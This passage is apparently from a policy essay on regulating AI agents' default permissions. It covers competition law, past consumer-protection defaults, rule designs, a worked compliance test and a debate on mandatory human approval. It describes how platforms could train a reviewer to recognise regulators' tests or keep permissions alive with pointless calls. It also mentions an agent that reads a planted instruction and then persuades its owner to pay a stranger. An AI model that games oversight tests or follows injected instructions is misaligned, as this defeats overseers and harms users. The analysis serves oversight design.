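Competition law may instead require platforms to give AI agents more access. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple and Google to let other companies' products work with the same phone features as Apple's and Google's own. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this requires for AI services on Android, where Google's Gemini has had privileged access. If Gemini can read the screen and operate other apps, a rival may be entitled to do the same.

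That need not cause overgranting, because a company can have the right to offer a feature without having it on by default. The act also lets a phone maker take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its operating system. But Google would have an interest in presenting restrictions on rivals as safety measures, while rivals would have an interest in calling every safety measure an obstacle. A fair rule would hold Gemini and its rivals to the same scopes and prompts, so that Google couldn't narrow rivals' access without also narrowing its own.

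### What earlier rules achieved

Companies can undo a protective default. After a 2010 US rule required customers' consent for certain overdraft fees, banks persuaded many of their heaviest overdraft users to opt in. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later found that about 9% of accounts paid 79% of all overdraft and bounced-payment fees. A default that 85% of customers kept could therefore still fail to prevent most of the harm.

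Fees eventually fell from about $12 billion in 2019 to under $6 billion in 2023, as large banks cut or dropped them under pressure from competitors and regulators. The default had been in place for a decade by then, so it can't explain why they fell when they did. In 2024 the bureau tried to cap most large banks' fees at $5, but Congress overturned the cap the next year.

European cookie law also relied on consent and let websites design the request. In 2019, Utz and colleagues tested consent notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if everything were off by default and each purpose had a separate choice. Most websites did not use this design. Nouwens and colleagues looked at 680 popular British sites in 2020 and found that only 11.8% met a minimal reading of the law. In their experiment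 with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Cookie banners became more even-handed where a regulator addressed the extra effort of refusing. France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million around the start of 2022 because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google then added a button to reject all cookies. An equivalent rule for agents would forbid a prompt that offers "always allow" in one click but hides "never allow" in a settings file. Kiro's approval card already offers both options.

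Choice screens remove the default and make people pick. From 2010, Microsoft had to show European Windows users a choice of browsers, but for over a year it failed to show the screen to about 15 million of them, and the European Commission fined the company €561 million in 2013. The screen's exact effect is unknown because Microsoft's browser was losing users outside Europe too.

Allcott and colleagues (2025) measured the effect better in a later experiment, in which they made a group of American desktop users choose between search engines. Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, since most Google users wanted Google. When the researchers paid others to use Bing for two weeks, a third preferred to keep it. When they switched people's default to Bing, many never switched back, apparently because they didn't get round to it. A choice screen for agents would probably suit people who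 already know how much supervision they want. Someone who has never used an agent has little to base the choice on, and would learn more from trying each setting for a week.

The ban on default passwords is the simplest of these rules and probably the easiest to keep. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices using a list of about 60 factory usernames and passwords. A unique password costs a manufacturer little and takes the owner almost no effort, and no company earns money when customers go back to "admin". Schneier (2024), in *The UK Bans Default Passwords*, noted that California had passed a similar law in 2018, effective in 2020, and argued that such rules benefit people everywhere. However, no published count of infected devices seems to isolate either law's effect, and millions of older devices stayed in use.

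An agent's default settings are harder to regulate than default passwords. Some rules would resemble a password rule because they would hardly affect users, such as a ban on storing API keys in readable form. A limit on internet access would be closer to the overdraft rule, because users would run into it several times a day and the platform could let them opt out.

### Four ways to write a rule

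The most direct approach is to prescribe the default setting. A law could require a sandbox to be on when a coding agent first runs, or forbid preselecting access to a whole account. An inspector could check compliance in minutes, and the rule would protect people who never read permission prompts. Such rules suit dangers that engineers already understand and protections that don't interfere with users' work.

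Critics reply that a rule like this would fix in law a design that changes every few months. A legislature acting in March 2026, when Claude Code asked for permission before most actions, might well have made that prompt mandatory. Five months later, Anthropic published evidence that people approved most dangerous commands anyway. The EU took about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, just to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties.

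The critics are right about prompts and reviewers, but their case against limits on what an agent can access is weaker. The principle of least privilege is decades older than language models, and a rule that an agent can't open the password file by default would make sense no matter who or what reviews its actions. Lawmakers could also give prescribed settings an expiry date. Britain's password regulations require a review only every five years, which would be far too slow for agents.

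A second kind of rule requires a result and lets the platform choose how to achieve it. Willis has proposed something similar for consumer finance, where firms would have to show through testing that customers understand what they bought. A platform could pass with a sandbox, a reviewer, better prompts or something nobody has thought of yet, which addresses the concern that regulation would freeze design. But companies optimise for whatever the test measures. Testing also costs money, which would burden a three-person company much more than Anthropic.

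If platforms were liable for the damage their defaults caused, no regulator would have to choose a setting or a test. Platforms would have a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent that damage, and they know more about their products than any official does. US law already limits consumers' losses from most card fraud, which gives banks a reason to look for it.

The EU is about to try a version of this. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and doesn't let companies exclude that liability in their terms. A clause capping liability at $100 wouldn't protect a company whose defective agent erased a customer's family photos. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It generally won't compensate someone whose private mail leaks or a company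 that loses its customer database, which are the typical losses from giving agents too much access. The victim also has to show that the product was defective, which is difficult if she clicked "Allow all". And a platform could respond to liability by adding more prompts to prove that users agreed.

The mildest option is disclosure, which would require each platform to publish, and show each customer, how much access its agents held and how much they used. A company might learn that its agents held 400 permissions and used 30 last month. Disclosure wouldn't require any particular design, and it would give insurers and buyers figures they now lack. Individual users would mostly ignore it, as they ignore most disclosures. Developers might act on it, since many removed permissions after Google's warnings.

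A high ratio of used to granted access can also mislead, because an agent that reads a mailbox it had no good reason to open improves its maker's score. Disclosure would work better if platforms also reported how often tasks succeed with narrower access, which they can measure by rerunning a sample of tasks.

These approaches can support each other. A regulator that starts by requiring disclosure will know more when it sets a test. A court deciding whether a default was defective could then consider how the product did on that test.

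### A worked example of a test

Suppose a regulator requires a platform to show that its default stops at least 80% of harmful actions, and to withdraw any access that an agent hasn't used for 30 days. The figures in this example are invented.

To check the first part, the platform plants harmful actions that never run in the sessions of consenting users. A user sees a test prompt only if the sandbox and reviewer leave the decision to her. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes checks on human oversight that range from simple checklists to costly empirical studies. This rule is at the costly end, since a checklist would confirm only that an approval prompt exists.

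Here is how one product does on 1,000 planted actions, among users who keep the default:

| Safeguard | Harmful actions that reach it | Stopped | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 1,000 | 400 | 600 go to the reviewer |
| Automated reviewer | 600 | 480 | It allows 60 and refers 60 to the user |
| User | 60 | 12 | She approves 48 |

The default stops 892 of the 1,000 actions, or 89.2%. Without the reviewer, users would have to stop two thirds of the 600 actions that get past the sandbox for the product to stop 80% overall. Players of Wauters's game stopped about two thirds when they were looking for threats, but Anthropic's testers stopped a far smaller share.

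The regulator should also count users who leave the default. Otherwise, a platform could pass with a default so irritating that only the most patient people keep it. Medical researchers do the same when they include patients who stopped taking their assigned drug in a trial's results. Suppose bypass mode stops 10% of harmful actions. If 5% of users switch to it, the product's score falls to 85.2% (0.95 × 89.2% + 0.05 × 10%), and it still passes. If 25% switch, the score is 69.4% and it fails. The platform would then have a reason to make its default tolerable and to stop advertising ways to leave it.

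This is a little harsh on platforms whose users switch to bypass mode inside an isolated container. The regulator could exclude those sessions if the platform can show that they ran in one.

The number of tests also matters. With 1,000 tests, a score of 85.2% has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the true figure is very probably above 80%. With 100 tests, the margin is about seven points, and the same score wouldn't be enough to show that the product meets the standard. A small developer may not have enough willing users for 1,000 tests. It could use a shared laboratory instead, but people there would know they were in a test.

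The regulator also needs to limit how many harmless actions the default blocks, perhaps to 1%, since a default that blocks everything would otherwise score 100%. It could set a separate pass mark for each kind of harm too, because a product can score well overall while doing badly on one kind. Suppose 700 of the planted actions delete files and 300 leak data, and a product stops 98% of the deletions but only 68% of the leaks. Its total is still 89%.

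Even then, the test measures only the safeguards, and some agents need them less than others. Suppose agent A attempts one harmful action in every 10,000 actions and its default stops 75% of those attempts, while agent B attempts one in every 1,000 and its default stops 95%. Over 100,000 actions, A does 2.5 harmful things on average and B does five, yet B passes the 80% rule and A fails it. A platform with a well-behaved model could fairly object to that. To correct for this, the regulator would also have to grade a random sample of ordinary sessions, and the sample would have to be very large because serious harm is rare.

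The 30-day rule is easier to run. Suppose an agent has 100,000 users who have each granted ten permissions, and the platform withdraws the 600,000 permissions that go unused for a month. If users restore 60,000 of them over the year, each user sees fewer than one extra consent screen on average, and 540,000 permissions stay withdrawn. If someone tries an agent once and forgets it, a thief can use the access for only 30 days, rather than the whole year under a permanent grant.

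The rule would disrupt some people's work. An agent that prepares a quarterly tax return would need new permission every time, and an overnight job would fail if its access had expired. To avoid this, the rule could let users keep a permission for a named recurring task. The rule also would not restrict access that an agent uses every day, which may be the most dangerous kind. It would have prevented the theft of the Vercel employee's access only if the office product had not used that access for a month beforehand.

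### How a platform could cheat

A platform could train its reviewer to recognise the tests. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. So the regulator would have to write the harmful actions itself, keep them secret and change them often. It could also compare the product's test results with how the product handled real incidents that users reported.

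To avoid the 30-day limit, a developer could have its agent make a pointless call with each permission every 29 days. An auditor could detect this in the logs. If the timing is random, about 7% (2 ÷ 30) of the permissions used just once in a 30-day window should have been used in the last two days. If 40% were, some of those calls were probably made just to keep the permissions active. Counting only calls that follow from a user's instruction would be more reliable, but the auditor would need records from both the agent's maker and the service the agent connects to.

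Broad scopes are a more legitimate-looking way around the rule. If a scope allows an agent to both read and delete calendar entries, the agent can keep the power to delete by reading one entry a week. The rule should therefore require the platform to replace such a scope with the narrowest one that covers what the agent did, where the service offers one.

A platform might also claim to have no default because it makes each new user choose at setup, even if the choice is between a large "Recommended" button and a small link to the alternatives. Cookie banners suggest that many companies would try this. The regulator could treat the settings most new users end up with as the default and test those. A single button that restores all expired access would similarly undo the expiry rule, so users should have to restore permissions one at a time, or at least one service at a time.

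All this checking requires staff, secret test material and access to logs, which is a lot to set up for products that may look different in two years. A government that can't pay for it would do better to prescribe a few limits on what an agent can reach, which an inspector can check by installing the product.

### Could a duty of human approval make users less safe?

There is a good argument that requiring a person to approve every important action would make things worse, though politicians will be tempted to require it after an agent causes serious harm. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker, Walter, who complained that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* criticizes Article 14 for relying on oversight without evidence that it works.

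There is now some evidence about agents, and it supports the critics when prompts are frequent. If a law replaced an automated reviewer with a tired user, the user would, on Anthropic's figures, approve most of the dangerous commands that the reviewer blocks. More people would also switch to bypass mode, or to an agent from a country without the rule. And once a user has approved an action, the platform can more easily blame her for it.

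To counter inattentive oversight, the AI Act has providers enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the act divides responsibility for this unevenly between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. They also question whether awareness is enough, since product design and working conditions cause much of the bias. A developer who knows about automation bias may still approve a prompt without reading it after answering 50 others since lunch.

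The opposing answer is that approval works when it is rare, concerns something the person understands, and can really be refused. European payment law is a fair example. Since 2019, banks have usually had to check a customer's identity with two separate factors, such as a password and a phone, before an online payment. A 2024 report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that the fraud rate on card payments was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not be required. Countries also differ in other ways, so the check can't explain the whole gap.

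This check stops thieves better than it stops mistakes, because it confirms who is paying, and a customer who has been fooled will pass it. People in Britain, which has a similar rule, lost about £450 million in 2024 to payments that criminals tricked them into making. An agent that has read a planted instruction could likewise give its owner a convincing reason to pay a stranger. But she would see the amount and the recipient, which is more than she can usually learn from a shell command.

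Approval also lets people make certain decisions themselves, a benefit that catch rates don't measure. People may reasonably want to decide whether to sign a lease or tell their family about an illness, even if a model would decide equally well. This is part of the reason the AEPD advises users to review decisions with legal, financial or health consequences.

Both answers can be right about different actions. Requiring users to approve every file edit would probably harm the people the rule was meant to protect. Requiring approval only for payments to new recipients, contracts, public posts and irreversible deletions might produce one prompt a week, and users might read it. The law should require this prompt in addition to automated checks, so that a person can stop an action the checks allowed but can't approve a blocked one with one click. Test prompts could show whether people refuse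 bad requests. If they don't, the legislature would have grounds to replace the prompt with something else, such as a 24-hour delay on large payments.
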